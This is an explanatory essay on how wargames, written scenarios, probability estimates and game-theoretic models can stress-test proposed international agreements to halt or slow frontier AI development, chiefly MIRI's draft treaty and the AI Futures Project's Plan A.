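# Stress-testing AI governance agreements with wargames and simulations

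## What the proposed agreements require and what a game can test

An AI governance agreement is a deal between states, or between states and companies, that limits the development of artificial intelligence. Most proposals include a compute limit, a pause, or both. A compute limit caps the number of chips a party may hold or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) it may use to train one model. A pause halts training or research that would make the most advanced AI more capable. No state has yet signed a binding agreement of either kind, so there is no record of how one holds up when a party cheats, panics or changes government. Researchers therefore use methods from military planning and arms control to test proposals in advance. The best known is the wargame, an exercise in which people play the parties and their choices affect what happens next.

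Two groups have published proposals detailed enough to test in a game. Both groups say that the United States and China must act together and that chips should be counted, but they disagree about how long the halt should last and whether the research should be public.

### The MIRI draft: a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian research organisation whose leaders argue that building superintelligent AI with methods like today's would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by members of MIRI's governance team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers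 can build ASI safely, potentially for decades.

The draft sets two limits on training compute. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring, neither of which is required below 10²² FLOP. These limits are low enough that, by the estimates Scher and colleagues cite, two models anyone can already download would have exceeded the Strict Threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

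A cap on computation does not stop AI capabilities from growing, because better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same computation each year. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances towards ASI or would make the agreement harder to verify.

Verification, the means by which parties check one another's compliance, begins with the hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Coalition governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power-consumption data, inspections and espionage. They would move these chips to monitored facilities and track each new chip from the factory. Research leaves fewer traces, so inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor it.

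An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would run all this. Scher and colleagues want it small so that the parties can change the rules quickly. Holdout states would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their ASI projects if necessary. The team wants to apply the halt worldwide because, by its rough estimates, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and the next contender would probably need a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere. They concede that the political will for such a deal does not exist, and that advances in AI could make the design inadequate before anyone adopts it.

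### AI 2040: Plan A: a slowdown

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that became widely known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. In July 2026 it published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which presents Plan A, a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

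Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, outlines it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI releases convinces an American president that he cannot restrain his own companies while China keeps racing, so he proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. According to *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, a reader's summary of the scenario, each country then declares its computing hardware, and new training stops while the two negotiate. In the early 2030s, companies resume training more capable models, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the parties pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. Superintelligence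 follows in 2040, but the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the principles behind this timetable in an interview recorded that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Slowing down provides more time. Publishing what happens in the data centres that train frontier models lets outsiders check safety claims, while data centres that serve customers stay private. Several companies in several countries then catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo sees this as a benefit because he fears a monopoly on AI. Axios' *First look*, a report on the scenario's release, quotes him as wanting openness about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

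The most unusual term covers what happens if the deal collapses. Chips keep accumulating during a slowdown, so if the parties went back to racing, they might have ten or a hundred times the computing power they had at signing, and the race would be faster than the one they had avoided. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's new centres, or the centres might be built in third countries (in Kokotajlo's example, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada), where an attack wouldn't kill anyone or start a world war.

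Plan A's claim to work between parties who distrust each other also depends largely on its authors' own estimates about concealment. Alexander reports that they expect the two governments to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a covert project run in breach of the agreement would need more than a decade with the remaining 1.5 per cent to gain a decisive advantage. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

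MIRI's proposal would prohibit research that Plan A would publish, and each approach leaves a different way to cheat. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open research could yield an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence would need only modest hardware, and counting chips would then achieve little. That reader wanted tight limits on who may learn of new methods, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter objected that both governments would then have the efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Kokotajlo argues that Plan A already includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that restrictions on speech would damage the public's ability to judge the risks.

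*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, makes a separate complaint. It calls the plan half a deal, with ample detail on making computing power visible but no procedure for deciding what to do with what the parties see. *total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats openness itself as the mechanism that produces regulation. A game could test that disagreement fairly easily by giving two teams the same published research, telling one that its economy needs the next model and the other that the safety evidence is weak, and asking them to agree on next year's ceiling.

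### What governments had agreed by November 2026

No agreement like either design is in force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of its board. None of these four commitments limits computing power or stops a training run. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the text provides neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (quoted in Republic World, *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*).

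On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

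Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle covers the use of AI but not its development.

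So the two proposals are contingency plans. Alexander defends Plan A as one, arguing that political change comes in crises and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then has the advantage. If he is right, officials may have to adopt such a plan within weeks, with little time to look for its faults.

### Why a plan needs an opponent

Whether a party keeps an agreement depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose a government has signed Plan A, and its intelligence service suspects that a rival has a hidden store of chips on its territory. If the government believes the rival is broadly compliant, it loses little by requesting an inspection and waiting. If it fears a breakout, in which the rival advances in breach of the agreement to gain a lead before others can respond, waiting could be its worst option. The rival has to guess which of these the government believes. If it is innocent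 but expects an attack on its data centres, it has reason to disperse its chips, just as a guilty rival would.

Plan A's destructible data centres raise the same difficulty. Kokotajlo wants them vulnerable so that a broken deal returns both sides to where they started. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay, argues that valuable and exposed assets tempt each side to seize or destroy them first, perhaps on a false alarm, and that the plan treats the host countries as mere locations, though their governments have interests of their own. Both accounts are coherent, and which would prove right depends on how frightened people in two capitals interpret each other's moves, which further analysis of the text will not reveal.

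Whoever writes a plan is badly placed to find out how it could fail, because one mind chooses every party's moves. Alexander acknowledges that in Plan A, America makes only good choices by narrative fiat, while other countries behave naturally and thwart it where they have reason to. This is a legitimate way to describe a goal, but it excludes American blunders and cheating from the things that can go wrong. The economist Thomas Schelling, who designed crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him. In a game, opposing players think of some of the things a planner would miss.

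In the famous American wargame Proud Prophet, played in June 1983, players tried out a strategy that Western planners of the time believed in. The planners thought that if a conventional defence of Europe failed, a few limited nuclear strikes would show resolve and bring Moscow to accept a ceasefire. The game drew on real war plans, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part in secret. Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who also took part, describes the result in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). When the American side made its limited strikes, the team playing the Soviet leadership took them as an attack on the nation and replied with an enormous salvo. The Americans retaliated in kind, and half a billion people died in the opening exchanges of the imagined war.

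Bracken also credits the game with changing policy, saying that it discredited ideas of limited nuclear war among the officials who mattered and that Washington's rhetoric softened afterwards. This claim rests largely on his own account, published almost thirty years later, and the Pentagon has released the after-action report only with heavy redactions. The timing also weakens his claim. Ronald Reagan had already said in April 1982, over a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and historians also credit other alarms later in 1983, including the NATO exercise Able Archer, with changing his outlook. Proud Prophet may well have shaken the people who played it, but the public record is not enough to separate its effect on policy from these other influences.

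Americans played the Soviet side, and they played only once, so the result can't be used to estimate how likely Moscow was to respond that way. But the plan needed Soviet leaders to see a limited strike as limited, and informed, unscripted players did not see it that way. If MIRI's coalition disrupted a holdout's ASI project, or Plan A's signatories destroyed a rival's data centres, they would also need the other side to see the action as limited.

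### Kinds of game, scenario and model

The term "wargame" covers exercises that answer quite different questions. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) separates teaching and exploratory games from analytic ones, which resemble experiments in that the designers control the variables, run the game many times and test a specific hypothesis. Other methods need no human players. The table applies each approach to a case in which an inspector finds unregistered chips under an agreement.

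| Method | Who makes the moves | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching wargame | People learning the subject | Do officials know what the text obliges them to do next? |
| Exploratory wargame | People with relevant expertise | What might a party do that the drafters never considered? |
| Analytic wargame | People, over many plays that differ in one controlled respect | Do players abandon the deal less often if inspectors must report within a week? |
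| Written scenario | The author | Do the steps follow from one another, and where could events have gone differently? |
| Formal model | Idealised parties in a set of equations | How likely must detection be before cheating stops paying? |
| Simulation | Software, equations or language models, run repeatedly | Which assumptions change the outcome most often? |

A written scenario takes the fewest resources of these methods and usually comes early, since its author has to specify who does what, and when. CFG, a European think tank that publishes AI scenarios, uses them to identify plausible paths and critical decision points, and says they are not predictions. Plan A is itself a test of this kind and calls the method "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with Kokotajlo. A formal model is stricter. It can prove that a party with given aims and given odds of detection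 will comply, but the proof is only as good as those assumptions. Examining whether a real cabinet would weigh the odds that way requires a game with players.

In a podcast from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, staff say that wargames are not simulations and that nobody should infer from one result that the same thing will happen in life. The foreword to *Forging Wargamers*, a volume from the US Marine Corps University, urges caution about software for a practical reason. Senior leaders like a computer that passes or fails a plan, but they learn nothing from the verdict if they cannot follow how it was reached. A negotiator told that a deal collapsed in a third of simulated runs would still need to find out which clause failed.

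League and Dawson would extend the word "wargame" to games that language models play, because people and AI systems will probably make future decisions together. That prediction is reasonable, but the two kinds of evidence are worth keeping separate. A game among officials gives direct evidence of how officials behave. Results from language models are evidence first about the models, and applying them to governments requires separate evidence that governments would act the same way.

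Analytic wargames are meant to give the firmest answers, but League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed did not adequately quantify statistical significance, account for bias or run enough control games. Limited money and time explain much of this. Senior players are scarce, differ in background and mood, and are under more pressure to act in a game than in real office. If a dozen officials play through an AI agreement twice, they may well find a way it could fail that its drafters had missed, but two plays are too few to show how often it would fail that way.

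## Writing the agreement as conditions and branches

Before players can test an agreement in a wargame, a designer has to turn its text into moves. For example, players can't act on a clause that obliges parties to permit inspections until they know who may ask for one, on what evidence, and what happens if the host refuses. For each clause, the designer writes down who must act, what that party can observe, what triggers the duty, what response should follow, and what happens if that response doesn't follow. Players will probably spend most of their time on the last item, because that is where they can bend the agreement.

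### From clauses to moves

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, many with deadlines, so it is a good text to practise on. The American-Chinese Executive Council decides by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the daily work. The table breaks down three of the duties. Its unit for hardware is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

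| Duty | Who must act | What they can observe | Trigger | Response due | If it does not come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Every party | Owners' reports and sales records at home; satellite images and power use abroad | The agreement enters into force | Within 120 days, list every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site | Another party can open a dispute, but no penalty follows automatically |
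| Approving a medium-sized training run | American and Chinese inspectors | Training code, data and planned FLOP | A developer plans a run above 10²² FLOP | Written approval from both countries' inspectors | The run cannot start |
| Changing a limit in an emergency | The Director-General, then the Council | Tests on models trained within the limits | Waiting would pose a security risk | A new limit at once, which the Council must approve within 30 days | The old limit returns |

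Each row contains a dilemma for the players. If a ministry handed in an incomplete register on day 120, the other side would have to guess whether the ministry had lost track of a university's old chips or was hiding some. Either country's inspectors may withhold approval for a training run, and the article does not require them to give a reason, so one country could delay the other's commercial models to win a concession elsewhere.

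Challenge inspections, which inspectors make at short notice at a suspected site, are harder to write out. Suppose American analysts notice that a Chinese aluminium smelter draws a great deal of power but ships very little aluminium. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to smelters because smelters and large data centres need comparable power lines. Under the draft, any party may request an inspection on credible information. If the Council approves, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. The host and the requester must both accept the inspectors, and no party has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year.

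But the Council approves inspections by consensus, China sits on it, and the articles make no exception for a member under suspicion. Beijing can therefore refuse without breaking the agreement. Washington could then open a dispute. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council would then rule, but China could block the ruling too. Washington could next try sanctions, or appeal to the UN Security Council, where China also has a veto. After that, or immediately in an emergency, it could take what the draft calls Protective Action, which ranges from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The Council would review such an action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in the hope that parties would wait for a ruling before using force, but the Council might never rule on a dispute between the two founding members.

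The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. A council of two can't copy that rule, because nobody would be left to vote. It could instead make a founding member's request enough for an inspection, within the yearly limit of 20. A designer could have teams play the smelter case with and without this change.

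China's answer to the inspection request is a branch point, a moment when events can go different ways depending on what one party does or learns. A designer should look for at least seven kinds, some of which will occur more than once: entry, refusal to join, delay, suspected breach, dispute, exit and expiry. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch how governments could enter their agreement in stages, starting with a joint declaration by heads of state, then advance notice of major training runs, then verified limits and finally the full text. Governments could stall at any stage. For each branch point, the designer writes one continuation in which the party meets its obligations and one in which it doesn't, and notes what everyone else can see at that moment. For example, the team playing Washington should know about the smelter's power supply but not what is inside the building.

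Just seven two-way branch points allow 128 different histories, so nobody will write them all out, but writing even one in full can reveal a lot.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone who proposes an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks "what happens next?" and whether the world is in equilibrium.

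Asking what happens next exposes proposals that stop at a goal. One example is the goal of beating China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work. Suppose America wins and has a year's lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the growth, and each choice leads to a different outcome. Another example is legal liability for AI companies. In the world of *AI 2027*, a leading American company is unsure whether its newest model is aligned, while a Chinese rival trails it by two months. The company can press on and risk losing control of the model, or shut it down and lose its lead. A liability law would help little at that point, though the researchers grant that it might have prevented some risky releases earlier.

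A world is in equilibrium when every party has already taken the actions that serve it best, given what the others are doing and the constraints it faces. If a story has a government honouring an agreement when it could gain by cheating, the author has to explain why in the story. The reason might be ignorance or a failure to coordinate. The researchers think people who propose international agreements easily forget this, even though countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for a way out.

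The method changed Plan A. Its writers wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best humans. When they wrote this out, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, and that much of the technology would not exist by then. They added an earlier crash programme to build it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. They report that the exercise also changed what they think deserves priority now.

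A general argument could easily have missed this gap. But the repair adds new conditions. Somebody has to fund the programme while the danger still looks remote, and the devices have to work by the date of the pause. A critic can now ask what the two governments would do if the devices were two years late. The researchers encourage such "what if?" questions, and their own examples include a company chief who secretly wants to be a dictator and a China that has had time to build its own chip supply chain.

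They also list the method's drawbacks. A story follows one path and doesn't show which details the outcome depends on, busy officials may not read it, and its vividness can make the author overconfident. They therefore treat a plausible success story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client has good reason to reject a builder who doesn't submit one, but needs more than a blueprint to decide who should get the contract.

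### Multiplying the conditions

A success story can also make a plan look likelier than it is, because the reader meets its conditions one at a time and finds each of them believable. Suppose an agreement works only if five things happen: both governments sign, the verification devices are ready, few chips stay hidden, the parties settle their disputes, and no new leader walks out. Suppose also that each has an 80 per cent chance. (This is an illustration, since nobody has measured any of the five.) If the conditions are independent, so that one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all five hold is

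0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33 per cent.

If inspectors use the same devices to find hidden chips and to verify declared ones, those two conditions hold or fail together and count as one. That leaves four factors of 0.8 and a 41 per cent chance that all the conditions hold. The plan looks noticeably better, although the individual estimates haven't changed.

Other kinds of dependence change the answer much more. If the five conditions were always met or failed together, the chance of success would be 80 per cent. If no two ever failed together, it would be zero, because each condition fails a fifth of the time and the five failures would account for every case. We can therefore learn very little about the plan from five separate estimates of 80 per cent until someone works out how the conditions are connected.

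The way to do this is with conditional probabilities. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

With five conditions, the designer puts them in order and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones have held. The figure for the devices is then the chance that they are ready given that both governments have signed. It could be higher than 80 per cent, because governments that trust the devices are more willing to sign, but it could well be lower if a crisis has pushed the two sides into signing within weeks. The estimate depends on how the governments came to sign, which is a good reason to write the story before assigning the numbers.

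Published estimates for Plan A combine in the same way. Its authors give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo gives it an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does. The chance of both is therefore roughly 4 to 17 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions can also understate a plan's chance of success, because it treats every failure as final. If a drafter adds a procedure that resolves half of the disputes that would otherwise have wrecked the deal, the probability of meeting the condition on disputes rises from 80 to 90 per cent, and that of the whole plan succeeding rises from 33 to 37 per cent, assuming the conditions are independent. For long agreements, multiplication can overstate the chance of success, since some conditions must hold every year. A deal with a 95 per cent chance of surviving any given year has a 60 per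 cent chance of lasting ten years, about as long as Plan A needs, and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty, which the MIRI halt might need.

Forecasters would normally get such figures from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of open problems the AI Futures Project published the day after the scenario, calls for more serious research into how often deals decay and how Plan A differs from earlier deals, especially in being a much bigger one.

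The record of earlier agreements is hard to use even before anyone applies it to AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews eight such agreements on arms and the environment. Whether the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons succeeded depends on the measure. About 190 states belong to it and only North Korea has used its exit clause, so judged by withdrawals, it is a great success. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that even one superintelligence, built anywhere, would be too many, and by that standard the treaty failed. Counting withdrawals also misses secret breaches. No party has ever left the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation.

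AI also differs from the subjects of earlier treaties in how fast it changes. Finke contrasts it with the depletion of the ozone layer, which was slow enough for governments to sign a convention committing them to research and leave the binding limits for later. Taking two years to correct a mistake may have been acceptable in an ozone agreement but would may make an AI agreement useless. A designer can still base a probability on past treaties, provided the reasons for adjusting it are written next to it, and should then repeat the calculation over a wide range of probabilities. A plan that depends on five independent conditions has an 8 per cent chance of success if each condition is 60 per cent likely to be met, and a 59 per cent chance if each is 90 per cent likely.

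### Branches missing from Plan A

Plan A works out one path in great detail, so it is worth checking what happens when a party leaves it. The best-developed objection concerns disputes between states. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode that the scenario sets in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job after its release. The economic value would be huge, but a model that picks up new abilities after release would undermine the safety cases that regulators rely on, which are arguments that a system is safe based on studying it before release. Chinese regulators are content, while American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally in the scenario,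 practices get banned everywhere once most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider them unsafe.

The critic replies that the two countries would settle the matter this way without any deal, except that they would know less. An agreement is supposed to narrow the range of questions settled by strength, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was meant to do for tariffs and subsidies. Both governments would also want to know which steps must come before the destruction of their data centres before they leave them open to it. The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight, since a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would willingly give a third country the deciding vote.

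Kokotajlo replied in the comments that his team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better than power politics and said the team would gladly adopt it if it worked. He also argued that even this loose arrangement, with open research and a mutual threat to data centres, would improve on the present. The critic responded that the looseness itself would deter governments, because the danger from AI seems diffuse and uncertain to them, while a rival able to cripple their economy would be a concrete danger from the day they signed.

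Kokotajlo's reply is a fair defence of Plan A once it is in force, but it does little to explain why anyone would join. The critic, though, may be too pessimistic about finding a procedure. Under the MIRI draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the United States and China can each veto an addition. If the same discovery were made under this draft and the two leaders couldn't agree, continual learning would stay off the list. The draft needs no tribunal or casting vote because it specifies what happens when nobody agrees. However, either country could block a valuable technique simply because the other had found it first, so a country that expected to make most of the discoveries would like the rule least. A wargame designer could give the 2031 dispute to several pairs of teams, half with this default and half with none, and compare how often they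 end up threatening each other's data centres.

A related gap appears a year earlier in Plan A, which has the parties resume building more capable models in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal the model weights. According to the AI Futures Project's list of open problems, that date could slip, and the parties would stay paused if they were obviously not confident. But the plan depends on both sides eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. If American engineers consider the safeguards sufficient and Chinese engineers don't, the pause continues, and the two sides have no set way to resolve the disagreement. The Americans may then suspect the Chinese of stalling to catch up.

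Whether China would join is also uncertain. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Chinese leaders would think of themselves as behind, as the story assumes, given their country's lead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. Kokotajlo conceded in his reply that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, or if it didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the party falling behind gains most from a truce. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a harder problem, which better information would not solve. Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI inside a consortium that exposes their research and constrains their military.

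Kokotajlo's view of the opening has also changed. According to the summary Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published with his 80,000 Hours interview, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. That path needs a branch for the case where the United States has slowed down and China declines to match it.

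The project acknowledges that other parts are unfinished. It has not decided whether the two countries should agree to limit AI superweapons, since a limit might let a cheat secretly gain a military advantage, but having no limit might lead to an arms race. It also has not defined its proposed cap on how persuasive AI systems may be, because the line between helping someone learn and convincing them is unclear. An undefined cap fails the clause-by-clause exercise because no inspector could tell when someone had broken it.

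### Leaving and resuming

None of the eight agreements that Finke reviewed sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the agreement's purpose has been met. An AI agreement needs criteria for ending because most of its advocates want development to resume one day. Finke's proposal assumes an agreement to cap training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO. The table compares the proposal's terms with those of the two larger plans.

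| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Superintelligence in 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved | Five years |
| Leaving early | 12 months' notice, during which the leaver gives up its large chip clusters | If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy data centres the other has built since signing | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |
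| Resuming development | The Council agrees to raise the limits | The governments raise a shared ceiling | The parties accept conditions that a new organisation has drawn up |
| If the parties disagree | The limits stay | Leaders bargain, and the pause may continue | They can agree on two more years; otherwise the limits end |

An agreement's default when the parties disagree determines which side gains by refusing to compromise. Under the MIRI draft, either founding member can keep the halt going by refusing to relax it. Under Finke's terms, a party that wants to race can reject every proposed condition, decline the extension, and be free to race after five years. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse would use the time to prepare. If the agreement capped only training compute, they could legally stockpile chips, and the race might restart with far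 more hardware. The AI Futures Project reports that the AI researcher Tom Davidson makes a similar complaint about Plan A, calling its growing stock of chips "dry tinder".

It is also hard to define readiness to resume. Scher and colleagues suggest a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to do the building. They leave the details open and make these suggestions in their discussion rather than in the agreement's articles. Finke rates several kinds of condition on how well they track the danger and how easily the parties can verify them, and none scores high on both. A date is easy to verify but does not measure safety. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but experts may disagree about whether it has happened. An absence of accidents would be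 easy to check, but anyone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

One of Finke's examples shows how a reasonable-looking test can mislead. Testers with good incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a compute limit had depended on the closed test, the parties would have raised the limit based on a result that the public challenge soon contradicted.

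The notice periods differ because they address different fears. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so four months' notice would let a signatory leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause. Under the MIRI draft, a signatory facing the same outsider would have to wait a year and surrender its chips, so it could not leave in order to compete. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to stop the outsider instead, by force if necessary. A game could give the same intelligence report about the outsider to two teams, one playing under each set of terms, and they would face different decisions.

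Plan A could also end less formally. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that in practice it would resemble the wartime coordination between Washington and Moscow, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, more than a signed treaty. It could adapt quickly, but it could also fade without anyone giving notice, as officials stop returning calls or send vaguer data. The designer has to decide in advance which of these signs the other team sees and whether any of them entitles that team to act.

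The MIRI draft has a formal exit, but a government that meant to build superintelligence would probably avoid it, because it would have to spend the 12 months' notice handing over the hardware it needed. It might do better to cheat in secret, or to expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that North Korea left the nuclear treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out, such as mutual kill switches and chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. The designer should therefore let a team that wants to leave choose between giving notice, cheating and expelling the inspectors, and write what happens next in each case.

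## Calculating whether compliance pays

Before letting players choose between keeping an AI agreement, leaving it and cheating on it, designers can usefully calculate which option would benefit each side most under stated assumptions. The calculation requires the value of each outcome to each side and the chance that the other side notices cheating in time to respond. Drafters can use the result to work out how good the monitoring has to be and how long a given standard will suffice, but not to forecast what a government will do.

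### The prisoner's dilemma between two AI powers

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a version with two AI powers, a leader and a follower six months behind, each of which can pause or advance. Each cell of the table lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second, and higher numbers are better.

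| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the leader expects the follower to pause, it gets a payoff of 2.5 by pausing too or 3.2 by advancing. If it expects the follower to advance, it gets 0.6 by pausing or 1.0 by advancing. Advancing is better for the leader in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the follower. Without monitoring, the only equilibrium is therefore a race in which each gets 1.0, even though each would get 2.5 if both paused.

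Gan builds the four payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out the benefits but not the costs, so:

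- cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- unanswered breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan concedes that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control. The game is a dilemma because of how it ranks the payoffs, and a government might rank them differently. A government that feared catastrophe enough to prefer a mutual pause to breaking out alone would comply without any inspectors.

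### What racing does to safety

Gan takes the danger of racing as given, whereas earlier models derive it from the racers' choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a skill level and choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Each team's safety level runs from 0 to 1, and its score is its skill minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

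Knowing more makes the race more dangerous in many cases. Take two teams with full enmity whose skills fall between 0 and 2. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Halving the enmity lowers these last two risks to 19 and 23 per cent. Knowledge adds risk because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether doing so would help. More competitors can undo the benefit of ignorance. With five teams and full enmity, the risk is 60 per cent even if the teams know nothing.

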